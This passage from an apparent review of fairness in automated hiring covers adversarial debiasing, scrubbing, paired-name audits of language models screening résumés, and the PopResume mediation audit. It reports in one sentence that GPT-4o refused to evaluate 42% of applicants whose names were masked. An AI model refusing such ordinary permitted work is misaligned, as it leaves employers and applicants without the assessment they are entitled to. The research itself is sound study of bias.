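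With the adversary, the model identified 199 of the qualified women instead of 137, and 216 of the qualified men instead of 219. Masking raised the figure for women to 191 but lowered it for men to 186. Some men had reached the shortlist only because their scores carried no penalty, and they lost that advantage when the model could no longer detect gender as easily.

Morales and colleagues found a similar effect when the bias favoured women. They trained a classifier to label faces as attractive, using data in which 70% of the people labelled attractive were women, and tested it on equal numbers of women and men. After they removed gender from the embeddings, recall rose from 62.6% to 87.5% for men and fell from 92.6% to 81.4% for women. Overall accuracy rose from 74.3% to 77.7%.

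Overall recall with the adversary is 83.0%, surprisingly higher than the 78.2% of the model trained on fair labels. Peña and colleagues suggest that removing gender made the model rely more on other features, but a model trained on fair labels already has no reason to use gender. The difference may come from some other effect of the adversary on training, or from variation between runs. Repeated training runs with an adversary on fair labels would help distinguish these explanations.

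### Scrubbing and gradient reversal compared

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Lighvan and Houthuys asked whether an adversary can replace scrubbing. They used nine ready-made text embeddings, ranging from older word embeddings such as GloVe to two OpenAI embeddings, and again left out the photographs.

Probes trained to predict gender from the biography and form data were 96.9% to 99.5% accurate with the original biographies and 74.5% to 80.2% accurate with the scrubbed ones. OpenAI's larger embedding leaked the most gender information in both cases.

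These figures are higher than the 65.5% and 68.2% that De-Arteaga and colleagues found for scrubbed biographies. Newer embeddings may capture more cues, but the data also differ. De-Arteaga and colleagues balanced gender within each occupation, whereas FairCVdb balances it only within each sector. Nurses and surgeons are in the same sector, so a biography that describes nursing can still suggest that its subject is a woman.

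Lighvan and Houthuys trained their adversary by gradient reversal. Ordinary training calculates how the error changes with each weight in a network, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. A gradient reversal layer sits between the hiring model's shared layers and the adversary. It passes numbers forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients by −1 on the way back. The same training step therefore makes the adversary better at predicting gender and changes the shared layers so that gender becomes harder to predict. The combined objective is

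L = L(score) + λ·L(gender).

The table shows results for the top 100, averaged over the nine embeddings. The 100 applicants with the highest fair scores are 49 men and 51 women, so each person accounts for about 2 percentage points of their group's recall.

| Biographies and training | Selection-rate ratio | KL divergence | Recall, men | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no adversary | 0.28 | 0.227 | 93% | 40% |
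| Original, adversary | 0.55 | 0.092 | 91% | 61% |
| Scrubbed, no adversary | 0.75 | 0.022 | 82% | 66% |
| Scrubbed, adversary | 0.76 | 0.024 | 88% | 69% |

On the original biographies, the adversary raised the ratio and narrowed the recall gap for every embedding. Scrubbing alone had a larger effect. Adding an adversary to scrubbed text narrowed the recall gap for five embeddings and widened it for four, but raised overall recall for all except one. Lighvan and Houthuys therefore recommend using adversarial training alongside scrubbing rather than in place of it.

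The average ratio after scrubbing is still below 0.8, and only two of the nine models without an adversary reached that benchmark. But with 100 places, a fair model would often miss it by chance. Recall is better evidence of remaining bias, since it was higher for men than for women with every embedding. All nine models ranked the same applicants, though, so they are not nine independent tests.

The size of the improvement fits the earlier worked example. With squared error, a cue that identifies gender with probability a passes on (2a − 1)² of the penalty. The probes averaged 76.5% accuracy on scrubbed text, which would leave 28% of the penalty. If the scores are roughly normal, the fall in KL divergence from 0.227 to 0.022 means the gap shrank to about 31% of its original size. The match is only approximate, partly because these models minimised absolute error, but it shows how most of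 the score gap can disappear while gender remains fairly easy to predict from the scrubbed text.

### Round-trip translation

Scrubbing leaves an applicant's writing style largely intact. Petkova et al. therefore scrubbed the biographies and then translated them into French and back with Google Translate. This is meant to preserve the meaning but replace the applicant's stylistic habits with those of the translation software. Besides scrubbing names, titles and pronouns, they replaced "mother" with "parent" and "fireman" with "firefighter", which hides gender but keeps the relationship or the job.

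They trained one BERT-based model on the original biographies and one on the altered ones, both with gender-biased labels.

| Measure | Original biographies | Scrubbed and translated |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the top 100 | 23% | 44% |
| Women in the top 10 | 10% | 50% |
| KL divergence, men and women | 0.237 | 0.015 |
| Mean error against biased labels | 0.018 | 0.043 |
| Mean error against fair labels | 0.050 | 0.049 |

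Petkova et al. did not test scrubbing and translation separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. Lighvan and Houthuys' BERT model, which used scrubbing alone, had 42 women in its top 100 and a KL divergence of 0.023. These results are close enough to Petkova et al.'s to suggest that translation added little, although the two studies used different scrubbing rules and networks. Translation may also introduce new cues, because French marks gender on many nouns and adjectives, and the software must choose a form even when the scrubbed English does not indicate one.

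The same treatment did not significantly reduce ethnic bias. FairCVdb's biographies contain little information about ethnicity, so this result doesn't show how well translation would work on text that contains more.

### Accuracy against biased labels

In Petkova et al.'s results, altering the biographies raised the error against the biased labels from 0.018 to 0.043 but hardly changed the error against the fair labels. As with early fusion, a low error against biased labels partly reflects how closely a model reproduces the penalty against women. An employer would see only the error against the biased labels and might conclude that the new model was much worse.

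The ranking can become much fairer without this second error falling, as happened here. Suppose half the applicants are women and the labels lower every woman's score by 0.10. A model that can detect gender scores men correctly and women 0.10 too low, for an average error of 0.05. A model that cannot detect gender deducts about 0.05 from everyone, so its average error is also about 0.05, but its ranking is fair.

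Removing gender and ethnicity information therefore spreads the penalty over all applicants without correcting it. This does not matter to an employer who shortlists the applicants with the highest scores. But an employer with a fixed pass mark would reject some men and some women whose merit is above it.

In Lighvan and Houthuys' four sets of results, the most accurate model used GloVe with original biographies and no adversary. Its error against the biased labels was 0.029, but it also had the lowest selection-rate ratio, 0.235, and the widest recall gap, 63 percentage points. The model that used OpenAI's smaller embedding with scrubbed biographies and no adversary had an error of 0.082, a ratio of 0.923 and a gap of 9 points.

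Lighvan and Houthuys took this into account when choosing their models' settings. For each embedding, they chose the settings with the lowest KL divergence among those that no other choice beat on both error and divergence. They also capped the error at 30% above that of the settings chosen for accuracy alone, or 10% for scrubbed text. The cap prevents a model from becoming fair by ignoring the applicants' merits. Because the error is measured against the biased labels, the cap can also exclude a model that has removed more of the penalty. They chose settings the same way for the models without an adversary, so the table's first row already reflects some effort to choose fair settings.

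### Testing with a new probe

Embeddings may still contain gender information when the adversary can no longer predict gender from them. The adversary is usually a small network, with 20 hidden units in the 2025 study, and it has to learn from embeddings that change throughout training. A larger probe, trained afterwards on fixed embeddings, may find cues that the adversary missed, just as a network with hidden layers found far more gender information than a linear probe in Öztürk and colleagues' experiments.

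Gradient reversal also has the weakness that it increases the adversary's error whether the adversary ends up guessing or consistently wrong. The usual error measure, cross-entropy, is 0.69 when the adversary gives each gender a probability of 50%. If the adversary gives the correct gender a probability of only 10% every time, the error rises to 2.30. Yet reversing those answers would identify everyone's gender correctly, so the information is still there. Further training lets the adversary correct its mistakes, but the process is not guaranteed to settle at the point where gender is unpredictable. The other two methods avoid this problem by pushing predictions towards uncertainty or towards one fixed answer, but they still depend on how good the detector is.

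In the 2025 study, for example, Peña and colleagues mapped the hidden layer with t-SNE, which places similar profiles near each other. After adversarial training, the profiles grouped by job sector, but men and women still occupied different areas within each sector. The selection-rate ratio had risen to 0.845, so gender affected the score less than the information left in the layer would have allowed.

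Neither the 2025 study nor Lighvan and Houthuys' study reports training a new probe on the layer after adversarial training. The SensitiveNets experiments tested the removal more thoroughly. Morales and colleagues trained new probes on the cleaned embeddings, and in 2020 Peña and colleagues trained a new hiring model on them with biased labels. That model would have reduced its error by using any remaining gender information, but its top 100 candidates were evenly split between men and women.

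### The need for demographic labels

Critics often object that these methods need data on people's gender or ethnicity, which many employers do not hold. A detector or an adversary cannot learn to recognise gender without examples, and Peña and colleagues made their word lists by comparing women's profiles with men's.

However, the people labelled by gender and ethnicity don't have to be the applicants. Morales and colleagues trained their detector on 3,000 people and used photographs of 21,000 others to preserve face recognition. They note that the two datasets can be separate and that the labelled one can be much smaller. But removal may work less well on people unlike those in the labelled set, as the higher accuracy of gender prediction on CelebA suggests.

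Some methods need no demographic labels. One removes words on a fixed list. Another, which Peña and colleagues describe in their 2023 review of earlier work, reduces the correlation between a classifier's output and the word embeddings of people's names, using the names in place of labels.

Checking whether the removal worked still requires gender or ethnicity labels for at least a sample of applicants, because selection-rate ratios, recall by group and probe accuracy are all calculated from them. Lighvan and Houthuys also used gender labels to choose their models' settings. An employer without such labels could remove the information from applicants' biographies but could not measure how much bias was left.

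### The loss of relevant information

Removing gendered words may also remove evidence of merit. "Psychology", "technology" and "engineering" appeared on Peña and colleagues' lists because they were more common for one gender, but they can also describe an applicant's qualifications. With masking, the BERT model's overall recall was 75.4%, compared with 78.2% for the model trained on fair labels and unmasked text. The difference may come partly from losing such words and partly from remaining bias.

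Even so, masking raised recall above the biased model's 71.2%, so in this experiment the benefit outweighed any loss. Adversarial training may discard less information than masking. On the t-SNE maps, the biased model's profiles were scattered and mixed across job sectors, and adversarial training made the sectors distinct again. Replacing a gendered word with a neutral equivalent, as Petkova et al. did, also keeps the meaning.

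Removing gender and ethnicity information is easier in FairCVdb than it would be in real hiring. The applicant's sector is the only part of a biography that affects the fair scores, and a model can still recognise it after many words are removed. When a real employer is hiring an engineer, "engineering" may be one of the most useful words to keep in a résumé.

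## Language models that see the same résumé under different names

Scrubbing usually starts with the applicant's name, but a recruiter can paste a résumé with the name still on it into a general-purpose language model and ask it to assess the applicant. Any bias in such a model comes from associations between names, groups and jobs that it learned in its general training, not from an employer's biased labels. The developer then usually trains the model further to behave acceptably, a step called alignment, which may weaken those associations or overcorrect for them.

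A name is an easy cue to change in a counterfactual test. Researchers can give a model the same résumé under two names, just as they can pair it with two faces.

### From field experiments to paired prompts

Economists developed this test for human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a larger version, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan put the gap in that larger experiment at 1.6 percentage points and copied its design, replacing the employers with language models.

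The researchers took 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of profiles for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. They differed only in the first and last name, which were distinctively Black in one profile and distinctively white in the other. A fixed prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The model received each profile separately. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. To measure the effect of gender, they compared men and women whose names came from the same racial group, in 48,048 pairs.

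Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, produced different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. Only the white name received a "yes" in 953 of these, and only the Black name did in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points.

In the table, positive gaps favour white names or men, and negative gaps favour Black names or women.

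| Model | "Yes" answers in the race test | Race gap (points) | 95% interval | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 | +0.11 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 | −0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 | −0.40 to +0.07 | −0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −0.73 to +0.02 | −5.80 |
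| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 | −0.63 |
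| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model that favoured white names or men by more than chance would explain. Of the other 13, all released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear racial gap. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are weak enough that, across 14 tests, they could be due to chance. Ten of the 12 newer models with gender results favoured women. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias has reversed between model generations.

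### The size of the gaps

Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6 points among human employers, but a gap in percentage points means less when a model advances nearly every applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about 92% of the white-named applicants and 90% of the Black-named ones, a selection-rate ratio of 0.98. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, where callbacks were rare, the ratio was 0.67.

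By the same calculation, only one gap in the table violates the four-fifths rule. Claude 3 Haiku advanced about 28% of women and 22% of men, a ratio of 0.79. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about nine applicants in ten, more than any employer could interview, so it would need a stricter prompt in practice, and its ratio might then be lower.

The answers also depend on more than the names. GPT-oss-120b returned "yes" for 13% of profiles in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same advertisements and prompt. This difference is far larger than any gap in the table, and Gao and colleagues do not explain it.

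### How firm the reversal is

The case for a reversal depends on a single model from 2023. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in alignment caused the reversal, but they did not test any model before and after alignment. They also argue that one mechanism shifted both the race and gender gaps, because models that favour white names tend to favour men. That pattern depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation between the two gaps is about 0.3 with GPT-3.5-turbo included and close to zero without it.

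Their race gaps also combine men and women, so opposite effects could nearly cancel out. An, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-4o on more than 360,000 randomised résumés. Kitahara and Yamaguchi report that these models gave Black men lower scores and overcorrected in favour of Black women.

The best-known evidence of bias towards white names comes from an older study of a different kind of model. In that 2024 study, Wilson and Caliskan added 80 names to real résumés and had three language models rank the résumés by how closely their embeddings matched a job advertisement's. According to the University of Washington, the models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and women's names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over white men's.

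In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data and explain that the 85% is the share of tests in which white names had a statistically significant advantage, not the size of that advantage. For one of the models, they compared white and Black men in shortlists of 50 and found an average selection-rate ratio of 0.763. The ratio ranged from 0.042 to 1 and fell below 0.8 in 55% of cases.

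The embedding models only compared texts, whereas Gao and colleagues' models answered a question, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. But two of the three embedding models also date from 2024, so the reversal, if it is real, applies to models that answer prompts and not to every language model of that age. An employer whose search tool ranks résumés by embedding similarity cannot assume that the old bias has gone.

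### Gender in English and Japanese prompts

The evidence that language models favour women is broader, but it does not fit a simple change from one generation of models to the next. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. They gave the models 120 real résumés in English, with either men's and women's names or neutral names followed by pronouns. In separate prompts, they asked how qualified the applicant was, whether the model would hire them and what it would pay.

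On average across all the models, women were 14% more likely than men to get the job, and they generally received higher ratings for their qualifications. Yet most of the models offered women less money than men. The gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries, and the largest was 11 cents, in Mistral's offers to consultants. An audit of hiring decisions alone would have found a bias in favor of women and missed the lower pay.

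Models of GPT-3.5-turbo's generation already favoured women in some tests. Studies of GPT-3.5 have reached opposite results. Using JobFair, a 2024 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found it biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men.

The preference for women also appears in Japanese, despite Japan's male-dominated corporate culture. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 men's and 12 women's first names, all with the surname Sato. Five models scored the applicants from 1 to 10 for jobs such as finance manager, secretary, doctor and nurse.

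Women scored 0.16 points higher on average. The effect was clearest in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, weaker in DeepSeek-V3, and not statistically significant in Llama 3.3 70B. Women also scored 0.14 points higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture. The effect was similar in finance and healthcare and across all four jobs, so whether a job is usually held by men or women made little difference.

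### The wording of the advertisement

Changing the job advertisement can reverse a model's preference even when the applicant stays the same. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for a Japanese recruitment company, asked six small open-weight models (anyone can download their files) how strongly they would recommend a job to an applicant. The prompt stated the applicant's gender or race outright and gave no other background.

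Women averaged 7.53 out of 10 for jobs advertised in communal language and 6.72 for jobs advertised in agentic language, while men averaged 7.11 and 6.85. The difference was significant for women but not for men. When the researchers showed the models only the job titles, the wording had no significant effect, so the descriptions mattered more than the titles.

They also compared advertisements that stressed equal opportunity with ones that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style.

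| Applicant | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 |

The second wording lowered the average score of Black applicants by 2.20 points and that of white applicants by 1.00. White applicants had the lowest average under both wordings, and the other groups' advantage mostly disappeared under the second, though Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the change as a penalty on applicants who are not white. Mistral was the exception, scoring white applicants 1.27 points above the rest under the "cultural fit" wording.

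These effects are probably larger than any in real screening, because the model can respond only to the label and the advertisement. Real résumés contain more information, and length seems to matter. In Wilson and Caliskan's study, cutting résumés down to a name and a job title increased biased outcomes by 22.2%, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

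### Why the tests disagree

The same preference can look trivial or overwhelming depending on how the question is posed. Suppose a model's internal ratings of applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a woman's name adds 0.1. If the model answers "yes" to every applicant above a fixed cut-off, the name changes the answer only for the 1% who would otherwise fall less than 0.1 below it, so the gap between women's and men's "yes" rates is one percentage point. If the model must instead choose between two copies of the same résumé, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, it picks the woman every time.

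In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had language models choose between one man's CV and one woman's in each prompt, then swapped the genders so that differences between the CVs cancelled out. Hoffstedde and colleagues report that nearly all of the 22 models preferred women across 70 professions. A forced choice like this detects slight preferences well but exaggerates their effect when an employer scores each applicant separately. It also complicates the results, because a model may favour whichever CV comes first.

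*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises two other studies of how test design affects measured bias. Vohra and Ravikiran made 36 planned comparisons of applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only in the name, and none showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Switching between rating and ranking affected the results about as much as race and gender did. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to compare different cues to the same group. The cues' effects on the models' answers only partly overlapped, so both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on which cue the researchers chose.

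Webster (2025) notes in *Fairness Is Not Enough* that names can signal social class, region and when a family immigrated, as well as gender and race. Names common among the children of highly educated Black mothers, for example, seem less distinctively Black to most people. A test that uses only the most distinctive names may therefore measure a reaction to class as well as race.

Names can also signal age. Hoffstedde and colleagues took their names from a study of children born in Japan between 2008 and 2022, the oldest of whom were about 18 when the research appeared. A model may treat such a name as unusual for a doctor or a finance manager. Gerszberg and colleagues used the most popular American baby names of the 2000s. Since the men's and women's names in each study come from the same years, age alone should not create a gender gap, but the results may not hold for applicants with older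 names, such as Linda or Gary.

A model can also appear fair because it is bad at evaluating résumés. Webster tested eight chat services and found that several with little apparent bias could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

### Telling the model to ignore the name

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt, but this has not worked reliably. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models to disregard the applicant's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. Women's average advantage fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could be due to chance.

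Gerszberg and colleagues tried telling the models that the company valued diversity and fair evaluation, but this seems to have increased bias in GPT-3.5. Its hiring rates for applicants with "she", "he" and "they" pronouns differed no more than chance would explain without the statement, but far more with it (p < 10⁻⁸⁰). Asking the models to give reasons did not consistently reduce bias either, and it made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

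Deleting the name works better. In the Japanese study, it removed almost the entire gender gap. This was bound to happen because the two versions differed only in the name. Real résumés contain other cues, such as the hobbies and languages that Tan and colleagues tested in Singapore, so deleting the name would help less.

The identical prompts received different scores in 17% of cases, even at temperature zero. This random variation was typically 0.57 points, more than three times the average gender gap, so an employer who tries one résumé under two names learns almost nothing from the comparison.

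Removing names can also leave applicants without a score. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced each name with a placeholder that marked it as private, GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the applicants.

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), all employees of the software company Eightfold, compared its Match Score with general-purpose models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. To reduce bias, they masked the names and told the general models not to judge anyone by race or gender. The ratio of the lowest racial group's selection rate to the highest group's was 0.957 for Match Score and between 0.640 and 0.809 for the general models. On gender, GPT-4o did better than Match Score, with a ratio of 0.997 against 0.933.

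These figures come from a vendor with a product to sell. They also compare different people with different careers, rather than the same résumé under different names, so the gaps could reflect proxies in the text, real differences in qualifications or both. Separating these requires a causal analysis. Match Score was also the more accurate model, but it had trained on hiring data, and accuracy was measured by whether employers had interviewed or hired the candidate. That measure favors a model that learns employers' habits, whether or not the habits are fair.

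### What people do with a biased recommendation

Employers often leave the final decision to a person, hoping the person will correct the software. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 people in the United States, recruited online. After exclusions, the data covered 1,526 decisions about 16 occupations, half high-status and half low-status.

For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the applicants were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. All four were similarly qualified men, and their names and membership of student or ethnic associations indicated their race. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included him. Every remaining decision therefore included either one or two white applicants.

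Participants first chose without help, then saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had written. Some recommendations were neutral. Others had a moderate bias, at levels the researchers had measured in the embedding models from the 2024 study, or the same bias in reverse. In the severe version, the recommendations included both applicants from one group and neither from the other.

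| Recommendations for high-status jobs | Chance of choosing mostly white applicants |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white applicants | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white applicants | 25% |
| Severe bias against white applicants | 9% |

The widely quoted 90% figure applies only to severe bias in high-status jobs. For low-status jobs, severe bias led participants to favour the recommended group about 85% of the time. With moderate bias, their choices closely matched the system's recommendation rate, with no statistically significant difference.

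A participant who followed the system still had to choose one person from the other group, which limits how much harm this design can show. At 90%, 95% of white applicants are selected and 55% of the others, a ratio of 0.58. At 75%, the ratio is 0.71, so even moderate bias would break the four-fifths rule.

Even participants who rated the system's recommendations as poor were 45% less likely to choose mostly white applicants for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white applicants. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias changed choices by an average of 4% when it matched common stereotypes and 49% when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may notice a familiar bias more easily than an unfamiliar one. If so, reviewers could be slow to notice newer models' preferences for women and Black applicants.

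Recruiters might behave differently, because most of the participants had little or no hiring experience and nobody got or lost a job because of their choices. However, hiring experience did not noticeably change how participants responded, and the researchers chose the four-minute limit to match the time pressure of real screening.

One possible remedy is to make reviewers think about stereotypes first. Before seeing the résumés, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links racial groups with high or low status. They were up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The overall effect was statistically significant, but none of the comparisons between individual groups was, and participants' test scores did not predict their choices.

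## Separating qualifications from proxies in the PopResume audit

A paired test measures only the effect of the name on the score. Women and men who do the same job also differ, on average, in education and years of experience, and a hiring model's scores reflect those differences. An employer whose scores favour men needs to know how much of the gap comes from experience and how much from names. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built *PopResume*, a large set of synthetic résumés, to separate the two.

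### Résumés drawn from population statistics

Inserting names at random breaks the usual relation between demographics and qualifications. A paired test such as the one by Gao and colleagues makes the groups equally qualified by design, so it cannot show how the model would treat the differences in qualifications between groups in a real applicant pool.

PopResume contains 60,884 résumés: 17,632 for registered nurses, 16,188 for schoolteachers, 13,370 for software developers, 7,784 for accountants and auditors, and 5,910 for construction labourers. Yu and colleagues sampled workers in each occupation from the 2023 American Community Survey and kept each person's combination of age, sex, race, state and education. They predicted years of experience with a model trained on the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which follows US households over time, and added random variation. They assigned first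 names by sex and age using Social Security records, and surnames by race using census counts.

Fixed rules turn each profile into a résumé. Education and age determine the degrees and graduation years, and experience determines the number of jobs, from one to four. The rules draw fictional schools, employers and duties at random from a pool for each occupation. Under the published rules, sex and race can affect the text only through these variables.

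Each résumé exists as text, as an image of the page, and as an image of the page with a synthetic photograph. An image generator made the photographs from prompts that gave the applicant's age, race and gender and asked for a headshot in formal dress on a white background. An image classifier's labels matched the intended gender and race every time, while another program's age estimates were off by 6.6 years on average.

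Four language models scored the text and four vision-language models scored the images, from 0 to 100 for suitability for the job.

### Direct and indirect effects

A mediator is a variable through which gender affects the score. Yu and colleagues divide the mediators into job-related qualifications (education and experience) and proxies (name and address). They adjust for age and region, which they treat as confounders, meaning variables that are related to both gender and the score but are not part of gender's effect on the score.

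Let Y(m, Wf) be the score of a man whose mediators are those he would have had as a woman. With E for the average, the three main effects are:

total effect = E[Y(m, Wm)] − E[Y(f, Wf)]

direct effect = E[Y(m, Wf)] − E[Y(f, Wf)]

indirect effect = E[Y(m, Wm)] − E[Y(m, Wf)]

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. The indirect effect splits into two path-specific effects, one through qualifications and one through proxies. A positive number means that the path favours men or, in the analysis of race, white applicants.

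Suppose a model starts every applicant at 50 points, adds 1.5 for each year of experience and deducts 5 for a name typical of women. Women average 12 years of experience and men 10, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men have such names. Women then average 50 + 18 − 4 = 64 points, and men average 50 + 15 − 1 = 64.

The total effect is zero, and the direct effect is also zero because the model receives no gender field. But the qualification part is 1.5 × (10 − 12) = −3, and the proxy part is −5 × (0.2 − 0.8) = +3. Women's greater experience offsets the penalty on their names, so comparing average scores would not reveal the penalty. A woman with a typical woman's name needs three years and four months more experience than a man with a typical man's name to get the same score.

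### Estimating the effects

Nobody can observe how a man would have scored with the mediators he would have had as a woman, so the audit estimates that average from the résumés it has:

E[Y(m, Wf)] = Σ E[Y | m, w, z] · P(w | f, z) · P(z)

Here z is a combination of age and region, w is a combination of qualifications and proxies, and the sum runs over both. The formula takes men's average score for each combination and weights it by how common that combination is among women of the same age and region.

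The estimator combines two kinds of statistical model. One predicts scores from gender, mediators and confounders, and the other calculates weights that make one group's résumés resemble the other's. The estimator starts from the predicted scores and corrects them with a weighted average of the prediction errors. This makes it "doubly robust", meaning that the remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors and vanishes if either model is right. To avoid testing a model on résumés it has learned from, the researchers divide the data into five parts and use models trained on four parts for the fifth. They call an effect significant if its 95% confidence interval, calculated from 500 resamples of the data, excludes zero.

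The estimator comes from medicine. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, asked whether pulse oximeters, which tend to overestimate blood oxygen in dark-skinned patients, change who is put on a ventilator. They found little effect on how often doctors ventilated patients, but a larger effect on how long ventilation lasted.

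Individual names are too varied for this calculation, so Yu and colleagues group them. They classify a first name as a woman's or a man's if at least 75% of the people who have it are of that gender, and as neutral otherwise. They sort surnames by race with a 50% threshold, and combine seven education levels into three.

### Five patterns of discrimination

The audit covers five occupations, three formats, two sensitive attributes and four models for each format, which makes 120 evaluation cases. Yu and colleagues identify five patterns among these cases, and a case can fit more than one.

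| Pattern | Cases | Example | Total | Direct | Qualifications | Name and address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect although the résumé does not state the attribute | 49 of the 80 without a photograph | GPT-4o-mini, nurses, gender | +0.23 | +1.89 | −0.41 | −1.25 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel | 6 of 120 | GPT-4o-mini, software developers, gender | −0.03 | −0.88 | +1.63 | −0.78 |
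| Qualifications only | 6 of 120 | Llama 3.1 8B, teachers, gender | +0.98 | +0.09 | +0.83 | +0.05 |
| Proxies only | 6 of 120 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, software developers, race | −0.77 | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.75 |
| Qualifications and proxies both matter | 53 of 120 | Llama 3.1 8B, software developers, gender | +1.19 | −0.11 | +2.76 | −1.46 |

Four more cases meet the stated definition of the "qualifications only" pattern but are not counted under it, apparently because their overall indirect effect is not significant.

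Most of the effects are small on a 100-point scale. The largest total effects for text were in Mistral 7B's scores, which favored non-white accountants by 4.3 points and non-white nurses by 3.1 points. The audit reports no shortlists or selection rates, so the practical effect is unknown.

The results for software developers show why the split is useful. In all four language models, men's education and experience raised their scores relative to women's by 1.4 to 2.8 points, while their names and addresses lowered them by 0.7 to 2.5. GPT-4o-mini's average scores for men and women were almost identical because three significant effects nearly cancelled, leaving a total effect of −0.03. An auditor who looked only at the averages would have passed the model.

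The race results are harder to interpret because they compare white applicants with everyone else. A model that favoured Asian applicants and penalised Black ones could show no effect.

### Why a résumé without a gender field shows a direct effect

If all 80 direct effects were truly zero, about four would be significant by chance, so chance cannot explain the 49 significant ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models infer gender or race from names, education or other details and use it in scoring.

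That explanation conflicts with the definition of a direct effect. A model that infers gender from a first name is using the name, so that effect belongs to the proxy route. Under the published rules, gender can reach the text only through the name, address, education and experience. If the estimator included all four in full, the direct effect for text résumés would be zero, however strongly gender affected a model's scores.

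The estimator uses name categories rather than the names themselves, so it can mistake an effect of names for a direct effect of gender. Suppose two equally common sets of names both count as neutral, but women make up 70% of the people with names in the first set and 30% in the second. If a model deducts 4 points only for names in the first set, women with neutral names lose 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points on average and men lose 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The estimator counts the 1.6-point gap between women and men in the same name category as direct, although all of it came through names.

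Measurement error is a known problem in mediation analysis. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* says it is imperative to measure mediators without error, and simulations in *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* showed that random error in a continuous mediator leads conventional methods to underestimate the mediator's effect.

In PopResume's results for gender, the direct and proxy effects have opposite signs in 41 of 60 cases, including all 12 for nurses. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scores accountants' résumés as text, for example, the direct effect is +5.25 and the proxy effect is −6.21. Grouping alone would usually divide a name's influence into two parts with the same sign.

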